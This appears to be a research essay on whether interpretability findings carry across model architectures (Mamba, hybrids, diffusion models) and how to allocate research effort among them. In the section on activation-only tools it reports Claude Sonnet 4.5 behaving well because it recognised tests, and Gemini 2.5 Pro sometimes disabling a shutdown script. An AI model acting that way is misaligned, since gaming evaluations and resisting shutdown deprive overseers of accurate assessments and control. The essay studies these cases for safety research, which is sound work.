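If a crosscoder feature has a sizeable direction in both models' dictionaries, both models represent it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of two models at a time. It compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained further. The researchers used steering to check features that seemed to explain differences in behaviour.

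All four models are autoregressive transformers, so "cross-architecture" here means variations on one design. The method could also compare a transformer with Mamba, because it needs only paired activations. To include a diffusion model, researchers would first have to decide which of its denoising passes to pair with the autoregressive model's single pass.

### The same induction rule, written one token late

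Wang and colleagues also looked for induction in Mamba, using sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that lets a changed activation affect the output only along chosen routes.

They ran Mamba on a sequence with a different token in place of B and copied the resulting recurrent state, one layer at a time, into a normal run just before the second A. Patching layer 17 had by far the largest effect, lowering the logit of B by 8 to 10 whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. The paper names layer 20 as the next most important and calls the other layers mostly irrelevant. However, its figures show that layer 12 had a larger effect than layer 20 when the As were 64 or 128 tokens apart, lowering the logit by about 2. Mamba may therefore use an additional route over longer distances.

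The group then patched what enters the state of layer 17 at each position.

| Position patched | Change in the logit of B |
|---|---|
| First A | 0.0 |
| B | 0.0 |
| The token after B | −16.8 to −9.1 |
| Two tokens after B | −0.3 to +0.5 |

Before each state update, Mamba applies a short convolution that mixes the current token with the three before it. At the token after B, the convolution collects information about both A and B, and the layer writes them into the state together. When A appears again, the layer uses it to look up B.

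Mamba uses the same induction algorithm as the transformer but implements it differently. Within a single Mamba layer, the convolution performs the function of the previous-token head, and the recurrent state performs that of the induction head. Wang and colleagues repeated their feature comparison with RWKV, but the circuit result covers only Mamba and may depend on its convolution.

The one-token delay is puzzling because the layer could write the pair to the state as soon as the model reads B, when the convolution already covers both A and B. Wang and colleagues found the same delay when Mamba had to choose the right name in a sentence about two people, but don't know why it occurs.

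A researcher who expected Mamba to follow the transformer's layout would patch the state's input at B, find no effect, and perhaps conclude that the model doesn't store B. The delay could also affect the feature comparison, because correlating the two models at the same token would understate the match if a feature became active one token later in Mamba than in Pythia.

Zeng and colleagues transplanted a block from Qwen into Granite, providing further evidence that different recurrent designs share an algorithm. Mohan and colleagues reported low functional similarity between Mamba and transformer circuits, which suggests the opposite, but they did not define their similarity score.

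### Matching features, different algorithms

Two networks can have the same features and still compute with them differently. The clearest example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task. The networks placed the numbers around circles, so that each number *a* had an angle (also written *a* below), and then used one of two algorithms to add them.

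The "clock" algorithm multiplies coordinates to add the two angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead:

½ (cos a + cos b, sin a + sin b) = cos((a − b)/2) × (cos((a + b)/2), sin((a + b)/2))

On a 12-hour clock, 3 + 4, 2 + 5 and 8 + 11 all give 7. The average positions of 3 and 4 and of 2 and 5 both lie in the direction midway between 3 and 4, and the average position of 8 and 11 lies in the opposite direction. All three averages are on one line through the centre, and the network determines the answer from that line. If the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 12 and 6, their average is at the centre and gives no information. The network then has to use other circles, on which it spaces the numbers differently.

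When trained on modular addition, networks with ordinary attention mostly learned the clock algorithm, while networks whose attention weights were held uniform learned the pizza algorithm. Some networks ran both in parallel. A researcher who looked only for features would have found numbers arranged in circles in every case. Replacing attention with a recurrent layer is a bigger change than holding its weights uniform, so Pythia and Mamba could share features and still use different algorithms. But modular addition is a tiny task with an exact answer, so these results don't show how often language models can learn different algorithms for the same task.

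The features found also depend on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the SAEs shared only about 30 percent of their features. SAEs that used the older penalty on feature strengths were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Wang and colleagues used the older penalty, which may have helped them get an average of 0.81 between seeds. With a less stable SAE, a comparison of Mamba and a transformer could show large differences that come from the SAE.

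### A task that one design can do and another can't

Some differences in algorithm are unavoidable, because certain layers can't do certain computations in one pass. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proves this for a task that combines counting with lookup. The model reads a string of n bits, then a question about one position j. It has to compare the bit at j with the parity of the whole string, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. The answer is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same:

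answer = Y_j ⊕ (Y_1 ⊕ … ⊕ Y_n)

The string 1011 has parity 1. If the question is about position 2, where the bit is 0, the answer is 1. A more realistic task of this kind would be listing the events in a log that happened while a certain user was logged in.

| Design | What it needs to solve the task |
|---|---|
| One Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers | No scratchpad |
| Attention layers only | A scratchpad that grows as some power of the input length |
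| Gated DeltaNet layers only | A state that grows in proportion to the input, however long the scratchpad |

A scratchpad is text the model writes for itself before answering. In the hybrid, the recurrent layer updates the parity with each bit, one attention layer finds the position in the question, and the other fetches the bit.

Steifer shows that a network using attention alone, with fixed depth and limited precision, is equivalent to a logic circuit of fixed depth. By a classic theorem, such circuits must be enormous to compute parity. A scratchpad can overcome this limit, but only if it is long enough.

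The proof for recurrent layers uses a counting argument, like Jelassi and colleagues' proof for copying. If two strings leave the network in the same state, it has to give the same answers to every later question about them. But at most two strings have the same correct answers to every question, so the network needs at least 2^(n−1) states, or n − 1 bits of memory.

These limits have little bearing on texts of ordinary length. A state the size of one Kimi Linear head holds 262,144 bits at 16 bits per number, so the counting argument rules out only longer strings. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist for the hybrid, not that training would find them. Steifer's recurrent layer needs each bit written twice and relies on how the computer rounds very small numbers. Ai2's researchers proved a similar result for Olmo Hybrid without a scratchpad, but unlike Steifer's, their limit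 on attention depends on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory.

Even so, the result limits how universal mechanisms can be. On long enough inputs, an attention-only model has to write out intermediate steps to reach the answer, while a hybrid can reach it without writing any. The two therefore can't use the same algorithm for this task, even if their features are similar.

### Shared text, shared objective or inheritance

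The convergence argument depends on different designs learning from the same text with the same objective. Recurrent and hybrid models usually share the transformer's objective, predicting the next token, but the computations available to them are different.

Diffusion also changes the training objective. In "The keys are on the table", a model could predict any of the six words with any combination of the other five visible, which makes 6 × 2⁵ = 192 different prediction tasks. Masked diffusion can use all of them, including the six used in left-to-right training. Those six shared tasks may be enough for the two kinds of model to learn similar features of word meaning, since the idealised proof by Huh and colleagues depends only on which things occur together, not on their order. Algorithms that depend on order are less likely to match. In Catruna and Radoi's small diffusion models, for example,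 the induction circuit had an additional next-token head.

Converted models such as Dream, DiffusionGemma and the recurrent Brumby pose a separate problem because they started with the weights of a trained transformer. If one of them resembles that transformer, the resemblance may come entirely from the inherited weights and not from shared text. Kong and colleagues could count the connections that Dream and Qwen share only because Dream started with Qwen's heads in their original places. Heads in separately trained models don't correspond by number, so researchers would first have to match them by what they do.

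One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train four kinds of model from scratch, combining either attention or recurrent layers with either left-to-right generation or diffusion. All the models would use the same text and tokenizer, and those with the same objective would be trained to the same loss. Each kind would need at least three random seeds to show how much models of the same design differ. Researchers would also train a group of left-to-right transformers on different text.

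The researchers would then convert some of the left-to-right transformers to diffusion and compare each converted model with its parent and with other transformers trained the same way as the parent from different seeds. They would also give some parents the same amount of extra left-to-right training, because any further training changes a model.

| Source of agreement | Models trained from scratch | Converted models |
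|---|---|---|
| Shared text | All four kinds agree about as well as two seeds of one kind, and agreement falls when the text differs | Resemble the parent and its siblings equally |
| Shared objective | Agreement is high only between models with the same writing order | Become more like diffusion models trained from scratch |
| Shared layers | Agreement is high only between models with the same kind of layer | Resemble all the transformers, however they write |
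| Inheritance | No agreement beyond what the other causes produce | Resemble the parent more than its siblings |

Several causes could operate at once, and the answer could differ between features, algorithms and implementations, so the researchers would have to test each separately. They could match features with SAEs or crosscoders, allowing for a delay of a token or so. To compare algorithms, they could patch each model on the same tasks and check whether the same changes to the input information have the same effects. For the diffusion models, they would do this both with only the earlier text visible, as in a left-to-right model, and with text on both sides. They could then compare the components that carry those effects to see whether the implementations match.

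Steifer's task would make a useful control. On strings too long for a small transformer to handle without a scratchpad, a hybrid trained to solve the task can't be using the same algorithm as a transformer that fails it. A similarity score that rated the two algorithms as equivalent would be too lenient to trust on the other tasks.

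## How should interpretability effort be divided between designs?

Until someone runs that comparison, researchers have to choose which models to study without knowing how many of their findings will carry over. They can follow the leading models, rely on tools that need only activations, repeat important results on hybrids, or start early on designs that few people use. These options overlap, but few people are available to work on them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that "pragmatic" interpretability, which applies simple tools to concrete safety problems, has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people, so a tenth of that effort would be three to six people.

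### Following the frontier

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made a detailed case for working on current models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and turned to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. To the objection that such AI may be nothing like today's language models, the team replies that if it arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably look fairly similar to current ones. Even if designs change later, the team considers "try hard to understand the current frontier" a fairly robust strategy, because researchers who follow it will adapt as the frontier moves.

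This argument favours studying whichever models lead, which would have meant studying a hybrid when Kimi K3 was the best open model. The team also prefers settings that few people have explored. It says a researcher can have far more impact by working on reasoning models than on SAEs, which already get plenty of attention. The same reasoning would favour studying a new hybrid over studying Llama again.

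The team also thinks that most insights into today's models won't be directly useful for future ones, and are mainly valuable for showing which methods work. If so, it matters less if a circuit diagram doesn't carry over to a new design than if the method that produced it doesn't. But methods can also mislead on a new design, as block removal did in Zeng and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.5-9B, so a method that works well on transformers needs testing again on hybrids.

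Findings about transformers can also shape the designs that replace them. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state-space models such as H3 and Based. If designers build a new layer to reproduce a known mechanism, earlier findings about that mechanism are more likely to apply to the new layer. But Potts uses the example to defend interpretability in general, not to argue for one architecture over another.

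### Tools that need only activations

Researchers can retrain probes, steering vectors and SAEs for a new design without first working out how its layers operate. Nanda and colleagues favour the simplest of these tools because they often work. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than the plain steering vector.

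Researchers can investigate some problems without looking at activations. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Researchers could use the same method on any hybrid or diffusion model that writes out its reasoning.

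Retraining a simple tool can take little compute. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* (2026) describes an SAE with 40,960 features, trained for one layer of a hybrid model on 200 million tokens with a single workstation graphics card. The SAE accounted for 87 percent of the variation in activations on code and reasoning prompts, which differed from its training text. By contrast, Barez and colleagues say that training cross-layer transcoders, the networks used to build detailed attribution graphs, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters.

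The main weakness of activation-only tools is that they usually read the residual stream, which contains a recurrent layer's output but not everything the layer has stored. *WriteSAE* (2026) addresses this by training SAEs on what recurrent layers write to their state. This method depends on the architecture because it has to suit the layer's update rule. Gated DeltaNet writes one product of a key and a value per token, while RWKV-7 writes two. In one head of Qwen3.5-4B, the SAE's features did no better than chance in a test of whether they could replace the layer's own writes. *WriteSAE* attributes this to the SAE's training objective, not the architecture. Either way, researchers have better tools for a hybrid's residual stream than for its memory.

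### Repeating results on hybrids and starting early on rarer designs

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that most research has covered only three families of models and that researchers may need to study more. They ask separately whether methods transfer to other models and whether conclusions do. Barez and colleagues think it is promising to work out which parts of interpretability depend on architecture. Both papers support studying a wider range of models, but neither goes as far as saying that researchers should routinely repeat central results on a hybrid.

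Such a rule would be easiest to follow for quick tests, such as the induction test on repeated random tokens. Ai2's matched pair, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, would be convenient models to use. A result that holds for both might still not hold for much larger hybrids, since removing the blocks that control retrieval had very different effects on even the two largest Qwen3.5 models.

Early work on rarer designs is appealing because few people do it and small experiments can still turn up something new. For example, Catruna and Radoi found that tiny diffusion models have induction heads that copy from later text. But Nanda and colleagues warn that such networks are so far from frontier models that researchers can easily study quirks that don't generalise. They expect stronger justification for work on toy models, and even on GPT-2 Small.

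The DeepMind team recommends that people who expect future AI to be very different work on topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures. Its example is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlapping keys for Anna and Anne cause a similar problem in a recurrent layer, and Barez and colleagues list superposition in recurrent states among the open questions. Research on superposition could be useful for several designs.

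Potts gives a more general reason for variety. He has watched neural networks and text generation go from obscure topics to the centre of AI, so he is reluctant to steer researchers away from any topic. His argument supports having someone work on diffusion models, but it doesn't help decide how many people should.

### How long new designs have waited

Researchers lose little by waiting if they can catch up soon after a design becomes important. Qwen3.5 is an encouraging case. Raschka dates its release to February 15, 2026. By March, a developer had published an SAE for part of one layer of the 9B model. GMT8 Press (2026) reported the release of Qwen-Scope, with SAEs for every layer of four Qwen3.5 models, on April 30, 74 days after the models came out. In May, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing model features, listed the set for the 2B model.

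The table compares this with other designs. It lists more than one kind of work for some models, because taking a first look at attention is much easier than training a set of SAEs.

| Model | Released | Interpretability work | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | December 2023 | *The hidden attention of Mamba models* | March 2024 | 3 months |
| Mamba | December 2023 | SAE features and an induction circuit, in *Towards Universality* | October 2024 | 10 months |
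| LLaDA | February 2025 | Attention sinks, by Rulli and colleagues | 2025 | At most 10 months |
| LLaDA | February 2025 | SAEs, in *DLM-Scope* | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | SAE for part of one layer | March 2026 | About 1 month |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | SAEs for every layer, in *Qwen-Scope* | April 2026 | 2.5 months |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | SAEs for the recurrent state, in *WriteSAE* | May 2026 | 3 months |
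| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* | 2026 | Under 7 months |

The short delay for Qwen3.5 has more to do with Alibaba making both the models and the SAEs than with the hybrid design. Qwen-Scope also covers Qwen3, an ordinary transformer family that Alibaba had released a year earlier, so its SAEs came much sooner after release for the hybrids than for the transformers. LLaDA was a research model with few users, which could explain its long delay at least as well as any difficulty with diffusion.

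The delay also depends on which release it is measured from. Alibaba used the same hybrid design in Qwen3-Next in September 2025, more than seven months before Qwen-Scope. Jamba, an earlier hybrid, came out in March 2024, and Bick, Xing and Gu didn't publish their study of retrieval in hybrids until 2025.

Reliable explanations also take much longer to develop than first tools. Researchers described the induction circuit four years after the transformer appeared, and Yin and Steinhardt narrowed the claim that it explains in-context learning four years after that. If hybrids follow a similar course, researchers will have SAEs within months of a popular release but may wait years for dependable accounts of how the models work. Early work is therefore more useful when it aims to explain the models than when it produces another set of SAEs.

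### What the shared software supports

Software has become less of an obstacle. Many researchers use TransformerLens, a library that lets them record and change a model's activations. Its developers used to rewrite each model by hand in the library's own format, and version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 keeps the standard Hugging Face version of a model and adds an adapter that labels its parts. It supported 48 architectures at launch, including Mamba, and now supports more than 9,000 models in over 50 families, according to the project's README.

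Two of these adapters cover Alibaba's hybrids. According to TransformerLens's documentation for Qwen3.5, the adapter treats attention as optional in any given layer, and the adapter for Qwen3-Next does the same. Analysis code written for models with attention heads in every layer will still need changes.

In April 2026, the Qwen3.5-4B SAE's developer wrote that neither TransformerLens nor SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, supported the model's hybrid design yet. TransformerLens now does, and SAELens may too. The developer recorded activations with ordinary Hugging Face code instead, so the missing support was inconvenient but didn't prevent the work. A third library, nnsight, attaches to PyTorch models in general, so it depends less on adapters for particular designs.

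An experiment on a hybrid can be invalid even when the model loads. *WriteSAE* warns that Qwen3.5's recurrent layers overwrite their state in place, so its researchers copied the whole cache before each condition. Otherwise, a second condition could start from a state that the first had already changed. Afendulev and colleagues found a separate problem, in which software silently ignored a restored state.

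The main difficulty with diffusion models is recording how they generate text. TransformerLens's basic command runs a model once, so even with an adapter for LLaDA, a researcher would have to repeat the command for every pass. A library with proper support for diffusion models would store the passes and the sampler's decisions together, so that a researcher could change an activation in one pass and follow the effects through later passes.

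### An illustrative calculation

Barez and colleagues recommend that funders estimate how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the money. A simpler version of that exercise can compare early work on hybrids with early work on diffusion models. The expected benefit is

B = p × f × m

Here p is the chance that many of the leading AI systems will use the design within three years, f is the share of current findings that don't carry over to it, and m is how many months sooner early work would produce replacements for those findings. A benefit of 1 is worth as much as having all current findings one month sooner. All the inputs below are assumptions.

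| | Hybrids | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the design matters (p) | 60% | 10% |
| Share of findings that don't carry over (f) | 30% | 50% |
| Months gained by early work (m) | 6 | 12 |
| Expected benefit (B) | 1.08 | 0.60 |

Hybrids get a much higher chance because Alibaba and Moonshot already use them in flagship models, while no known diffusion model is a frontier flagship. The figure for findings is lower for hybrids because they keep some attention layers and still generate text from left to right. The 12 months for diffusion matches the gap between LLaDA and *DLM-Scope*. The 6 months for hybrids leaves room for explanations that take longer to produce than Qwen-Scope did.

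With these inputs, early work on hybrids is worth 1.8 times as much, if the two cost the same. Since the formula only multiplies, changing any one input by a factor of more than 1.8 in diffusion's favour reverses the ranking. Some of these changes are much more plausible than others:

| Input changed | Assumed value | Value at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that diffusion matters | 10% | 18% |
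| Findings that don't carry over to diffusion | 50% | 90% |
| Months gained by early work on hybrids | 6 | 3.3 |
| Chance that hybrids matter | 60% | 33% |

Findings are unlikely to fail on diffusion models 90 percent of the time, since most of these models are transformers and some inherit their weights from autoregressive ones. The chance that diffusion will matter could still be 18 percent. One strong diffusion model from a leading developer could justify a much higher estimate.

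The months gained on hybrids depend on what other groups do. If Alibaba would release the same tools within 2.5 months anyway, an outside group could gain at most that much time by building them first, and the benefit would fall to 0.45, less than for diffusion. An outside group would gain more by studying what Qwen-Scope leaves out, such as the recurrent state, or by testing which parts of a hybrid cause its behaviour.

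The same assumptions also suggest how much value present findings would keep. Suppose hybrids take over, diffusion takes over, or neither does, with chances of 60, 10 and 30 percent. The average share of findings that still apply is then

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.77

Work on autoregressive transformers could therefore keep about three-quarters of its value even if these models are more likely than not to lose their lead. Treating the outcomes as mutually exclusive is a simplification, because some models, such as DiffuMamba, belong to both groups.

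A routine check of an existing result is useful if the design comes to matter and the result fails on it. The probability of both is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 percent for hybrids and 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent for diffusion models. If learning that a result fails is worth half as much as the original result, a check is worthwhile when the effort it takes is worth less than half that percentage of the original study's value. The limit is therefore 9 percent for hybrids and 2.5 percent for diffusion models. Running a probe or an induction test on a second model could easily fall below the hybrid limit, but tracing a whole circuit again usually wouldn't.

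These figures support keeping most researchers on the leading models, adding checks on hybrids that take little effort, and studying the recurrent state more than researchers do now. They also justify some work on diffusion, but even three full-time researchers would be 5 to 10 percent of a workforce of 30 to 60 people.

### How soon the next design could arrive

Another design may replace both hybrids and diffusion models, and how soon that happens affects how much early work on them is worth. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that even people who think human-level AI will require a new paradigm shouldn't assume it is far off. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so by that rule the next advance of the same size should take about nine more years,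 with a 25 percent chance that it arrives within three.

Both figures follow from assuming that today is a random moment in the interval between two such advances. If t years have passed since the last one, the chance of another within r years is

P = r / (t + r)

With t = 9, this gives 10 percent for one year, 25 percent for three and 50 percent for nine. Alexander expects faster progress than this because there are more AI researchers than ever and AI systems will increasingly help them.

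The rule is a weak basis for planning because its answer depends heavily on which past advance counts. Alexander's list of landmarks ends with models that reason at length before answering, which he dates to 2024. For advances of that size, t is only two years, and the rule gives a 25 percent chance of another within eight months. Smaller changes can also disrupt interpretability. Moonshot's Attention Residuals altered the residual stream, though no one called it a new paradigm.

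Alexander also argues that leading developers won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing ideas, then rapid scaling of whichever one works. Alibaba and Moonshot added recurrent layers without waiting for a stall, so major changes in design may still come before one. But if he is right about stalls, the next design may already be described in a published paper, and interpretability researchers will have little time to prepare once developers choose it.

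That doesn't make early work on any one candidate a good bet. If there is a 25 percent chance of a new design within three years, and five candidates are equally likely, each has a 5 percent chance. If the other inputs are the same as for diffusion, early work on one candidate would have an expected benefit of 0.3, half the figure for diffusion. Work on superposition and other topics that apply to several candidates would be safer.

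Short and long timelines to dangerous AI can both weaken the case for studying new designs early. If dangerous AI arrives within a year or two, it will probably resemble current models, as Nanda and colleagues expect. If it takes decades, researchers will have time to study its design after that design becomes common. Early work is most valuable on timelines between these, which are long enough for the design to change but too short for researchers to catch up afterwards. Researchers may catch up faster than in the past if AI coding assistants can rerun old experiments on new models.

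Some people in AI safety expect the successors to today's models to reason by passing internal vectors from one step to the next instead of writing their reasoning as text. Such models would be recurrent in a stronger sense than Kimi K3, which has recurrent layers but still reasons in text. But even the people who expect this think these models will be hard to build, and don't expect them to beat transformers while transformers keep improving with scale.

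If they are right, the main loss for safety research may be the written reasoning. The DeepMind team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading what the model wrote, and researchers would no longer be able to do this. Tools that read activations would become much more important. Opinions differ on how hard such networks would be to interpret. At least one researcher who studies recurrent networks finds them easier to interpret than language models, though he admits he is biased.

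Researchers studying a hybrid's recurrent state, or the vectors that DiffusionGemma carries between passes, have to follow information through repeated updates without a written record of it. The methods they develop could also help them study a more recurrent successor. This is another benefit of work on both hybrids and diffusion models that the calculation leaves out.
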